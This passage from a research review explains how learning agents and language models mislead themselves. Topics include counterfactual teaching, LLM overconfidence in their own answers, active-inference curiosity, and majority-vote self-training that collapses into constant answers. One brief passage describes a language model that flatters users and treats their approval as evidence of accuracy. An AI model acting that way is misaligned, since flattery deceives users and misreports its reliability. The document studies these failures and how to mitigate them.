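P(prize in box 1 | do(opens box 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

The "do" means that someone set the action from outside instead of observing it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Seeing the sprinkler running is evidence about the season, but turning it on yourself is not. Updating on an observation is called conditioning, and setting the value yourself is called intervening. In both cases you can expect the pavement to get wet, so you can still infer an intervention's effects.

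To select the right calculation, the model needs information about what causes what. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, certainty would be justified. Ortega and colleagues note that the brain seems to handle a similar problem by sending its senses a copy of each motor command. This would keep it from mistaking the body's own movements for outside events, and may be why people cannot tickle themselves.

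The self-deluded model satisfies the martingale property. Its belief in box 1 jumps to 1 in half of its games and to 0 in the other half, so the average stays at 1/2. But the model is miscalibrated, because it is always certain and right only half the time.

### When the error compounds

With one box to open, the error lasts until the model looks inside. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An agent with a model of this expert played 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best.

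Suppose the agent gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best, plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely on an ordinary machine as on the best one, so the probability it gives machine 3 should fall to about 8%. But the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. If the agent counts its own play as the expert's, the factor of six outweighs the factor of three and the probability rises to 33%. A win would raise it to 82%, so playing a machine makes the agent more confident in it, win or lose. The agent is then more likely to play the same machine again, so this is a case of runaway belief drift.

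The agent made this error in three runs. In one, it never played the best machine and played the same wrong one in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. In another, it also settled mostly on a wrong machine, and in the third it found the best one. When the agent treated its plays as interventions, it found the best machine in all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why the error could persist.

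The error compounds here because the agent gives more weight to its own action than to the result. If the best machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a loss would divide the odds that the chosen machine was the best one by 19, and the agent's belief in that machine would fall. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect little harm where observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

### Training the error away

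Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model predicts the expert's action and then takes an action of its own. The expert, who can see the hidden information, then reveals the right action, and training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. Because the model's own actions were guesses, they contain no clue to the hidden information, and the model learns not to treat them as evidence. The method needs an expert available during training, because a recording in which the expert opened box 1 cannot show what the expert would have done next if the model had opened box 2.

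Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that the model doesn't need the expert if it trains on the real results of its own actions. The prize was behind every box the expert opened, but it is behind only half the boxes the model opens, so a model retrained on its own games learns to expect the prize with probability 1/2. This requires the hidden state to vary independently of the model's choice and the environment to supply the result. A bigger model or more recordings of experts would not help, since the model already predicts the experts correctly.

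Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The first ten digits of its code are the same in every game and the last five are random. The experts know the whole code, so the model learns that the lock opens once a player has set the last five switches. When the model sets those switches itself, its choices are guesses, but it still predicts that the lock will open.

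Delusion is measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which is zero when they agree. Retraining on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced this measure from 1.386 to 0.177. If the true chance of success were 25%, a prediction of 100% would score 1.386 and one of 53% about 0.18. Retraining mostly corrected the model's predictions of its own success. Its success rate barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no way to determine the last five digits.

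Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model that retrains on its own text, without any outside result, will only confirm its errors. The same risk arises when a model trains on the answers it gives most often.

### Whether current language models still do this

Both papers used toy examples. Douglas and colleagues suggest that language models could make the same error, for instance by guessing that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper, then reading that guess and treating it as established. Developers now train language models heavily on the models' own outputs, which should reduce the problem, but in recent experiments models still put too much trust in what they had written.

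Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, and then asked again. The second prompt showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, the confidence of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, almost exactly matched its accuracy. When the answer was visible, the model was overconfident by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the prompt contained no new information about the city.

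The visible answer also made the model harder to correct. When a supposed second model disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible. Gemma usually corrected the visible answer when the researchers replaced it with an obviously wrong one, so it was not simply copying. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, had a similar bias.

This resembles self-delusion, but the cause seems different. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, the effect disappeared. If the model were mistaking its own words for those of an informed stranger, attributing them to someone else should not have weakened the effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the same pattern in six open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than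 in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced this overconfidence.

Models can also distinguish their own text from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models' uncertainty about the next word was three to four times lower when continuing their own text. The effect was nearly absent in models that had not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The lower uncertainty may be justified, since a model that has settled on a topic can predict its own next words better. But it suggests that models have some of the information they would need to discount their own answers, and the confidence experiments suggest that they do not use it that way. The models studied were much less capable than the best available, so newer ones may differ.

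Models are also worse at correcting errors in their own output than identical errors in outside text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures this "blind spot", roughly the share of errors a model could fix elsewhere but leaves in its own work. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, so asking a model how sure it is may not reveal the problem.

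Even so, the models' beliefs are not fixed in the clinical sense. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as a Bayesian should. It still overreacted when the answer was visible, after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing it.

### From one mistake to the next

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that when small Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, they were more likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The pattern remained among answers that contained both kinds of claim, which suggests that it is not only due to some topics being harder.

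In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a model's earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn and asked for a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made by turn 100, even when the models were very large.

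One explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, in which a model takes its past actions as evidence about what kind of agent is acting and so predicts that its future actions will be no better than that agent's. Here the model wrongly infers a hidden fact about the author of the text, whereas in the box game the hidden fact is about the world.

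Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning before each answer stopped the effect. Qwen3 models that did so were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models that did not reason, deleting the history also helped, but telling them to check their work was not enough. But reasoning does not always protect a model. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that reasoning models given a wrong draft tended to make errors with a similar structure, even when told that the draft was wrong. Reasoning may help less there because a model has to read a draft to revise it.

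More recent models are affected too, though less uniformly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks that a user explained bit by bit. They then replayed the user's messages, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". On tasks graded pass or fail, this turned 303 of 595 failures into passes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since repeated runs of similar edits did not always agree. Average scores rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, and replies to coding tasks got worse. In a smaller sample, filler of the same length as the original replies helped just as much, so the benefit did not come from shortening the conversation.

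Training can reduce the harm without deleting anything. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used a model given the whole task at once to teach a copy of itself given the task in pieces. This is similar to counterfactual teaching, with the better-informed copy as the expert. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this training restored performance to 92–100% of the level they reached when given the whole task at once.

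Otherwise, the system needs a way to choose which parts of the history to keep. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that replacing a model's past replies with one-sentence summaries often did no harm. But a request to shorten the second paragraph makes no sense once that paragraph is gone. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) therefore proposes having a model check the history for errors that are carrying over, and rebuild the task from the user's messages if it finds any. The errors also affected the model that was checking for them, so its own input needed the same treatment.

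## A simulated bacterium that learns only from where it goes

An agent that moves around keeps getting new observations, unlike a language model rereading its own mistakes, but its model of the world determines where it goes and therefore what it sees. In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) studied "bad bootstraps", in which an early mistake in the model can steer the agent away from evidence that would correct the mistake and towards data that entrench it.

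The agent is a simplified *E. coli* bacterium looking for the source of a chemical. At each step it senses only whether it is facing up the chemical gradient (positive) or down it (negative). It can run, which moves it one unit forward, or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. A good strategy is to run when the gradient is positive and tumble when it is negative, but the bacterium has to discover this. Its model consists of four estimates, one for each pairing of an action with a current gradient, of how likely that action is to lead to a positive gradient. These estimates start at random values. The bacterium can learn what an action does under a given gradient only by taking that action under that gradient.

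### How the trap closes

Suppose the bacterium is facing the source. Running would keep the gradient positive nearly every time, while tumbling would do so about half the time, since about half of all directions point towards the source. But the bacterium's initial estimates are 30% for running and 60% for tumbling. It prefers positive gradients, so it tumbles. After many tumbles, its estimate for tumbling has dropped to the correct value of about 50%, but this is still higher than 30%, so it keeps tumbling. Because it never runs in a positive gradient, it never corrects its estimate for running.

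The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the bacterium overestimates the value of running in a negative gradient, it runs, finds that the gradient stays negative, and lowers its estimate. Only an estimate that is too low persists, because the bacterium doesn't try the action, as with the man who stays indoors.

Tschantz and colleagues let agents learn for 4,000 steps and then tested whether they could get more than 50 units closer to the source. Of the agents that acted only to reach positive gradients, 36% failed. Letting them learn for 10,000 steps made no difference. One failed agent that the researchers examined tumbled continually, for the same reason as in the example.

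A rough calculation suggests that unlucky starting values alone could produce a failure rate close to 36%. An agent gets trapped if its estimate for running starts below 50% and also below its estimate for tumbling. If each estimate is equally likely to start anywhere from 0 to 100%, this happens 37.5% of the time. The simulated agents' starting values may have been distributed differently, so the match may be partly coincidence.

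Tschantz and colleagues describe the cycle as compounding the model's errors, but in this example the false estimate for running stays at 30% while the estimate for tumbling improves. The example therefore shows self-confirming sampling without runaway belief drift.

### Acting to learn as well as to succeed

The remedy in active inference is to choose the action with the lowest expected free energy. For this bacterium, the expected free energy of an action u is

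G(u) = −E[ln Q(θ | s, o, u) − ln Q(θ)] − E[ln P(o)]

E is an average over what the agent expects to happen. Q(θ) is the agent's current belief about its four estimates, and Q(θ | s, o, u) is what that belief will become after the agent takes the action, senses o and infers the state s. The first average therefore measures how much the agent expects to learn, which is the action's epistemic value. P(o) is a fixed distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. The second average, the instrumental value, is higher the more the agent expects to get those observations. Because of the minus signs, the action with the highest total value has the lowest G.

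The general formula also includes a term for how much the agent expects to learn about the current state of its surroundings. Tschantz and colleagues left this term out because their bacterium always senses the gradient correctly.

They compared four kinds of agent, training 300 models of each kind for each learning period. To test a model, they placed the bacterium 400 units from the source and let it move for 1,000 steps without further learning. All the agents used expected free energy during the test, so any differences came from the models they had learned.

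| What the agent sought while learning | Success at reaching the source | Accuracy of the whole model | Failed completely after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred observations and information | best, and learned fastest | intermediate | 0% |
| Preferred observations only | little better than untrained | lowest | 36% |
| Information only | improved with learning | highest | 0% |
| Nothing (random actions) | improved with learning | highest | 0% |

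Random actions produced models as accurate as the purely curious agent's because this world has so few situations to explore. In a larger simulated world, the curious agent's models were considerably more accurate than those produced by random actions.

### Why the most accurate model was slower to learn

The curious and random agents spread their experience over all four combinations of action and gradient, so they also learned what happens when a bacterium runs away from the source or tumbles while facing it. This knowledge is rarely useful to a bacterium that navigates well. The balanced agent, which sought both information and preferred observations, spent more of its time running up the gradient and learned more about that than any other agent did. When the researchers reversed its preference, it learned most about running down the gradient.

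Tschantz and colleagues conclude that such models work partly because they are inaccurate. More precisely, the agent saved time by not correcting errors that didn't matter. A bacterium given all four correct values without having to learn them should have navigated at least as well. Tschantz and colleagues also have in mind the inaccuracy of P(o), which in effect amounts to a prediction that the bacterium will mostly meet positive gradients. This would be false if the bacterium drifted at random, but it becomes true because the bacterium acts on it. That inaccuracy does help, but it is a preference written as a prediction, not a mistake about what actions do.

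Leaving errors in place is also a disadvantage if the goal changes, because the agent may then need the parts of the model it neglected. Tschantz and colleagues concede that a fuller model might be better in that case.

The goal-only agents had the least accurate models overall, yet they made the smallest errors when predicting the results of actions they had chosen themselves. A bacterium that always tumbles can learn exactly what tumbling does and still be wrong about running, and its experience won't reveal the mistake unless someone makes it run.

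### What curiosity can repair

Tschantz and colleagues examined how curiosity helps by letting an agent with a failed model continue learning with expected free energy. At first the agent still tumbled, because tumbling seemed more likely to lead to a positive gradient. As it learned about tumbling, there was less left to learn, so the epistemic value of tumbling fell while that of running stayed the same. After about 900 steps, running had the higher total value. The agent ran, found that the gradient stayed positive, and kept running. The switch took this long partly because the researchers had set a learning rate that gave each observation a thousandth of its normal weight.

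Curiosity also helped a robot navigate in *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025). A robot that pursued only its goal largely stayed in place, while one that also valued information moved around and worked out where it was.

But the bacterium that recovered was wrong without being confident. Running and tumbling started with the same epistemic value, so it was equally unsure about both. If its preferences give positive gradients a probability of 0.9, tumbling, at 50%, has an instrumental value 0.44 higher than running, at a supposed 30%. Tschantz and colleagues multiplied instrumental value by 1/10 to keep it in the same range as epistemic value, which reduces the difference to 0.044.

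If the agent's 30% estimate is based on the equivalent of four observations, the expected information from another run is about 0.106. Once the agent has little left to learn from tumbling, this outweighs the 0.044 and the agent runs. If the estimate is based on the equivalent of 100 observations, the expected information is only about 0.005, and the agent never runs. The estimate is equally wrong in both cases. Epistemic value depends on the agent's own beliefs, so the agent expects to learn little wherever it is confident, whether or not it is right.

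*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes another drive to explore, which arises when the goal-related part of the formula compares whole distributions. An uncertain prediction conflicts less with the goal than a confident prediction of missing it, so untried plans look better than plans the agent is confident will fail. This drive also depends on the agent being unsure.

Even an agent that knows it is uncertain may not benefit from curiosity. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that in a common class of simple models, if observations are equally noisy everywhere, every action teaches the agent the same amount, so curiosity gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. An agent also has to be able to use what it learns. In a task in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026),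 agents that valued information but compared only fixed sequences of actions reached the best outcome in 12% of episodes, while agents that planned how to respond to what they might find did so in 95%.

### Agents that are confidently wrong

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves how extreme the effects of false confidence can be in AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate and then acts to maximise its expected reward. The paper constructs a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI, which gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy but gives no further reward once it deviates.

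As long as the agent obeys, the dogmatic hypothesis makes the same predictions as the agent's ordinary mixture of hypotheses, so no observation changes its probability. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent is 99% sure that deviating would be disastrous. Deviating then has an expected value of at most 0.01, so the agent will stick to a policy that earns 0.02 even if another would earn 1. It applies Bayes' rule correctly and has not ruled out the truth, but it doesn't learn the truth because it never deviates.

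Leike and Hutter suggest adding a separate drive to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as one option. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that is 99% sure of disaster would act on the alternative about once in a hundred draws. Unlike a curiosity bonus, this does not require the agent to expect the test to be worthwhile. But the belief is sometimes true, and a single test could then be ruinous.

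Another option is to increase the weight on curiosity. In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) proved the first guarantee that agents minimising expected free energy can both learn the truth and limit their losses. The guarantee requires a weight large enough that, for at least one available action, the weighted information gain is at least as large as the expected cost. The weight therefore has to be greater when the agent expects to learn less. In the bacterium example, a bacterium with 100 observations' worth of confidence would need about 20 times as much weight on curiosity as one with four, for the same expected cost.

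These results do not settle what happens to a confidently wrong agent. One step of the proof equates the information the agent expects to gain with the information it gains on average, which holds only if the agent's prior correctly describes how often each possibility occurs. In the simulations of learning, agents initially gave the truth a probability between 0.25 and 0.7, so none began nearly certain of something false. Li and colleagues warn that their guarantees can weaken when the model is misspecified.

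Bad luck can also produce false confidence in an agent with a reasonable prior. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026), when an agent repeats an action N times, the typical error in its estimate shrinks as 1/√N, but the expected information shrinks as 1/N. Between 100 and 10,000 repetitions, the error falls by a factor of 10 and the information by a factor of 100. If the weight on curiosity is fixed, the agent can therefore lose interest while its estimates are still wrong enough to matter.

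They proved that for any such weight there is a small problem in which an agent that always takes the action that looks best has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently abandoning the right action. To fix this, they use the square root of the expected information, scaled by how much is at stake. But with a fixed goal, this method has no better guarantee than giving a bonus to actions the agent has seldom tried.

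In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks estimate how much reward each action will bring, an agent can even be confident about places it has never been. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks on separate clusters of data. Researchers often use disagreement between networks to measure uncertainty, but these ten agreed too closely in the gaps between clusters. An agent relying on them would have little incentive to explore those gaps.

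Diaz-Bone and colleagues added fixed random functions that keep uncertainty high in regions far from the data. They also partly reset some of the networks periodically, because without resets the networks became less able to adapt and exploration stalled. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, reached more new states and earned more reward than strong alternatives. So false confidence is sometimes caused by a fault in how the agent measures uncertainty, and designers can fix that fault without knowing what the agent is wrong about.

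### When the truth is not among the options

More exploration may not help if the agent's model cannot represent the truth. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) extended expected free energy to include information about the model's structure, so that an agent seeks the observations that best distinguish rival models. But the agent can only choose between models it already has, and they call the method a partial solution to the problem of discovering unknown rules.

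In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the economic theory of misspecified learning to language models. A model that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy may flatter users, receive approval and treat that approval as evidence that it was accurate. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, so the paper recommends changing which explanations the model can represent as well as what it is rewarded for.

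Seeking information can even make a misspecified model worse. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) explains that the error can depend on both how wrong the model is and how far the chosen data differ from the conditions in which the model will be used. The method in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) allows for the model being wrong, which leads to better choices about where to explore.

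An extreme case would be a bacterium whose model treated positive and negative gradients as one state. It would predict its next state perfectly whatever it did, because there would be only one. Kandemir and Çelikok proved that an agent can keep categories that are too coarse, however it explores, if it judges them by how well they predict its next category. An algorithm that judges them by how well they predict future reward avoids this, because every set of categories then has to predict the same thing.

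## Language models trained on their own majority answers

If developers reward a language model for agreeing with itself, it can end up like the bacterium that treated every gradient as the same. In ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems, a program compares the model's answers with the true ones and rewards matches. A majority-vote reward replaces the true answer with the model's most common answer. This appeals to developers because true answers are expensive to collect, and nobody may have them for problems beyond human ability.

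### How agreement becomes a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set out one version of the algorithm:

1. Take 16 problems and have the model answer each one 32 times.
2. For each problem, treat the most common final answer as correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every attempt that ends in that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Adjust the model so that attempts with above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely.
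5. Repeat with new problems and the adjusted model.

This often works because correct attempts all give the same answer, while wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and each wrong answer only rarely, the right answer will win nearly every vote, and training can raise that rate towards 100%.

The same process does harm when one particular mistake is more common than the right answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far one round of training could raise the probability p of the majority answer:

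new p = k × p / (k × p + 1 − p)

The less training penalises changes to the model, the larger the factor k is. Suppose k is 1.65, and the model gives a certain wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time and other answers 15% of the time. After one round, it gives the wrong answer 57% of the time and the right one 31% of the time. After two rounds, these figures are 69% and 23%, and after ten, it gives the wrong answer 99% of the time.

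In practice each round of training goes only part of the way, so the majority answer's probability rises more slowly. But He and colleagues proved that if the same answer keeps winning and each round makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is correct.

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 1.65, as Bayes' rule would after an observation with that likelihood ratio. But the round adds no new evidence about the problem. It counts the model's prior again as evidence, as in circular inference. Because the resulting change is predictable, it violates the martingale property.

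This is also runaway belief drift, because each time an answer wins the vote, it becomes more likely to win the next one. A few early votes can decide which answer the model ends up with. Suppose the model makes 32 attempts per vote, and gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. The right answer would still win about a third of votes by luck. After one round of training on the wrong answer, it would win about 4%, and after two, well under 1%.

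### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model from Alibaba, on each of three sets of problems without giving it the answers. On contest problems from outside the training sets, its peak accuracy was about double that of the original model, whichever set it had trained on. For two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers.

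The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. The self-trained model's accuracy at first rose as fast as that of the model trained on true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the other model kept improving. At its peak, the self-trained model reached about 75% of the other model's final performance. Accuracy collapsed similarly on one of the easier sets when training made more than two passes through it.

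As accuracy fell, the model's reward for matching its own majority answers jumped, and so did the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its next-word probabilities and the original model's. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1.

This happens because the reward depends only on agreement. A model that answers 1 to everything always agrees with itself and so earns the highest possible reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* about a model that answers 0 to every maths problem. Training may reach this solution when giving a constant answer is easier to learn than solving the problems.

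A constant answer is a different failure from the one in the 45% and 40% example. In that example, the model became certain of something false about a particular problem, which resembles a delusion. After the collapse, its answer hardly depended on the problem, so it is hard to say that the model believed anything about it.

Small training sets seem to protect against the collapse. When Shafayat et al. trained the model on the 30 problems of a 2024 maths exam, its attempts at nearly every problem came to agree on one answer, but its accuracy stayed high. Once all 32 attempts at a problem agree, none has an above-average reward, so the model learns nothing more from that problem. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the attempts disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem would remove all of that disagreement. He et al. found that another small Qwen model was stable for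 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but not when trained on 512 or more.

Researchers often call this failure "model collapse", but the term is better known for what can happen when developers train a model to imitate text written by earlier models. Rare content disappears first. If 1% of texts mention some fact, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of omitting it, and a model trained only on that sample cannot pass the fact on. Shafayat and colleagues cite later work on how to prevent this, for example by mixing generated text with real data or by filtering it with a reliable checker. They consider it an open question how far those findings apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards instead of imitating text.

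### Other models, subjects and rewards

A model can also be trained on its own confidence, without comparing several attempts. Confidence-based methods reward an attempt when the model gave high probabilities to the words it chose, or when its probabilities were concentrated on a few words. He et al. compared majority voting with four such rewards on the DAPO problems. In each case accuracy rose and then fell.

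The collapse took different forms. A reward based on the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra word multiplies that probability by another number below 1. Two rewards for low uncertainty per word led to repetition, since a word is easy to predict if the model has just written it several times. Majority voting and a measure called self-certainty, which compares the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, deteriorated most slowly. He and colleagues adjusted the training settings for each method, but this mostly changed when the collapse came. Even with the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps.

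Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested two of these rewards, majority voting and self-certainty, on Qwen models and Meta's Llama models in maths, science and graph puzzles. Majority voting improved only models that already had extra training in maths. A general Qwen model learning science with this reward made temporary gains but collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

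Rahman and colleagues then looked for what the failing models lacked. Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the cause. But in maths, even when Llama's answer was right, its written reasoning often did not support it. When they trained a small Llama model on worked reasoning before the majority-vote training, it improved where it had previously failed. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. Training it first on 52 billion words and word fragments of mathematical text made the improvement larger, provided the worked reasoning followed.

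All of these models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Shafayat and colleagues saw the collapse even in a 14-billion-parameter model, on the DAPO problems. These experiments cannot show how long a much more capable model would take to collapse. A model that is usually right when its attempts agree has more to gain from majority voting and should take longer to collapse.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

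*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training a model on its own majority answers raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 66.4% to 85.2% on a standard set of 500 maths problems. If training had only strengthened the majority answer to each problem, the vote would not have become more accurate, so the model must have learned something from some problems that helped it with others.

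Their explanation is that training combines the updates from all the problems in a batch and applies them to the same parameters. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own vote accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. A single wrong vote therefore does little damage, and the harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong votes add up.

Suppose a model trains on 256 problems, each of which, if labelled with the true answer, would push the model 0.15 units in the same direction, towards better reasoning. Together they would push it about 38 units. Now suppose the majority vote is wrong on 64 of the problems, and each wrong vote adds an error of 1 unit. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of their number, to about 8 units. But if all 64 errors point the same way, they add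 up to 64 units and outweigh the useful push.

Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five Qwen and Llama models. After they corrected for noise from the choice of problems, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and they calculated that the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

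They also corrupted the true labels on purpose, and found that errors with a shared pattern did much more harm than the same number of random errors. On their scale, 1 means an update points in the same direction as training on uncorrupted labels, and 0 means it is unrelated. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the score stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule that favoured short answers, it fell to 0.29, and at about 30% it was slightly below zero, so training would have made the model worse.

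This rebuts the claim that a model can learn nothing from wrong votes, but it doesn't show that training on majority votes works as well as training on true answers. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each. After 20 steps, the accuracy of its majority vote on the 500 test problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true answers. Errors from successive steps only partly cancelled, and they built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs lasted only 26 steps, although each step used 16 times as many problems as in Shafayat's experiments.

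The two sets of results are compatible if errors start out unrelated and become related later. Mistakes on different maths problems usually have little in common, so at first they cancel out. Once a model starts to give the same answer to many problems, its wrong votes all go to that answer and no longer cancel out. This explanation is a conjecture, because Wilson and colleagues did not follow training into a collapse. They expect majority voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, and when a model returns to the same problems until the errors accumulate. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, similarly warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

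### When the right answer disappears from the vote

Average accuracy can hide losses on many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed each problem through majority-vote training in three models. The models already solved 44.5% of the problems and kept solving them. They learned to solve only another 0.7%, and became less accurate on 21.6%.

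The damage was concentrated in the weakest model, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On the same 500 maths problems that Wilson and colleagues used for testing, it got worse at 53.8% of them and learned to solve 0.2%, yet its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute such gains to the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve. A stronger Qwen model got worse at only 0.8% of the problems.

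Wilson and colleagues found a better balance of gains and losses. Of 66 difficult problems on which their model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct one after 20 steps, and few correct majority answers became wrong. But almost none of those problems were in the training set, whereas Lin's models trained repeatedly on the problems being tracked. Training on a wrong majority answer may do little harm to a model's answers to other problems, even as it gradually fixes the model on that wrong answer.

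On the problems that the Llama model eventually got wrong, the right answer at first won the vote about 58% of the time. By the last third of training it almost never won, and the model rarely recovered. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the "extinction window".

One proposed warning sign is the flip rate, which is how often a problem's majority answer changes from one step to the next. It can be measured without knowing the correct answers. In the example above, the majority answer would change often while the two answers were at 45% and 40%, and almost never once they were at 69% and 23%. In the experiments, the flip rate rose early in training and then dropped, and accuracy visibly fell only after that. The right answer made up 41.1% of the Llama model's attempts during the period of frequent flips and 3.3% after the flips stopped.

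A low flip rate can also mean that the model has settled on the right answer. Lin and colleagues therefore look for problems whose majority answer used to change often and has since become stable. Even these answers may be correct, so the flip rate can help identify where a check would be most useful but can't determine which answer is right. The search also misses problems the model has consistently gotten wrong from the start.

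### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with their true answers, and used them to find when accuracy peaked. At that point, the model's accuracy on other tests was also close to its best. This method requires some true answers, but far fewer than ordinary training does.

Another option is to use the original model's votes throughout training. A wrong vote then stays wrong, but the labels cannot shift to match changes in the model's behavior. In Shafayat's experiments, this made training more stable with little downside. But Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, fixed votes delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for fresh votes, even though the fixed votes were right almost as often. The feedback between the model's answers and its labels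 seems to make majority voting more effective as well as more dangerous.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on only the easiest third of the problems, and it did not collapse in three passes over them. They could choose these problems without knowing the true answers by taking those on which the original model's attempts agreed most. However, the attempts soon agreed almost completely, so the model may have had little left to learn.

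In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) train a model more cautiously when its attempts disagree. Their method makes three changes to majority voting. It gives some weight to every answer the model produces, with more weight for more common answers. If no answer gets enough votes, it treats all the attempts as wrong and penalises them. It also makes the model learn less from problems on which the original model was inconsistent, using weights that are calculated once and never updated. The table shows average accuracy on six maths and science tests for the two models they trained on DAPO problems.

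| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Majority vote | 42.2% | 30.6% |
| Majority vote, easy problems only | 42.8% | not reported |
| Majority vote, fixed labels | 43.1% | 32.8% |
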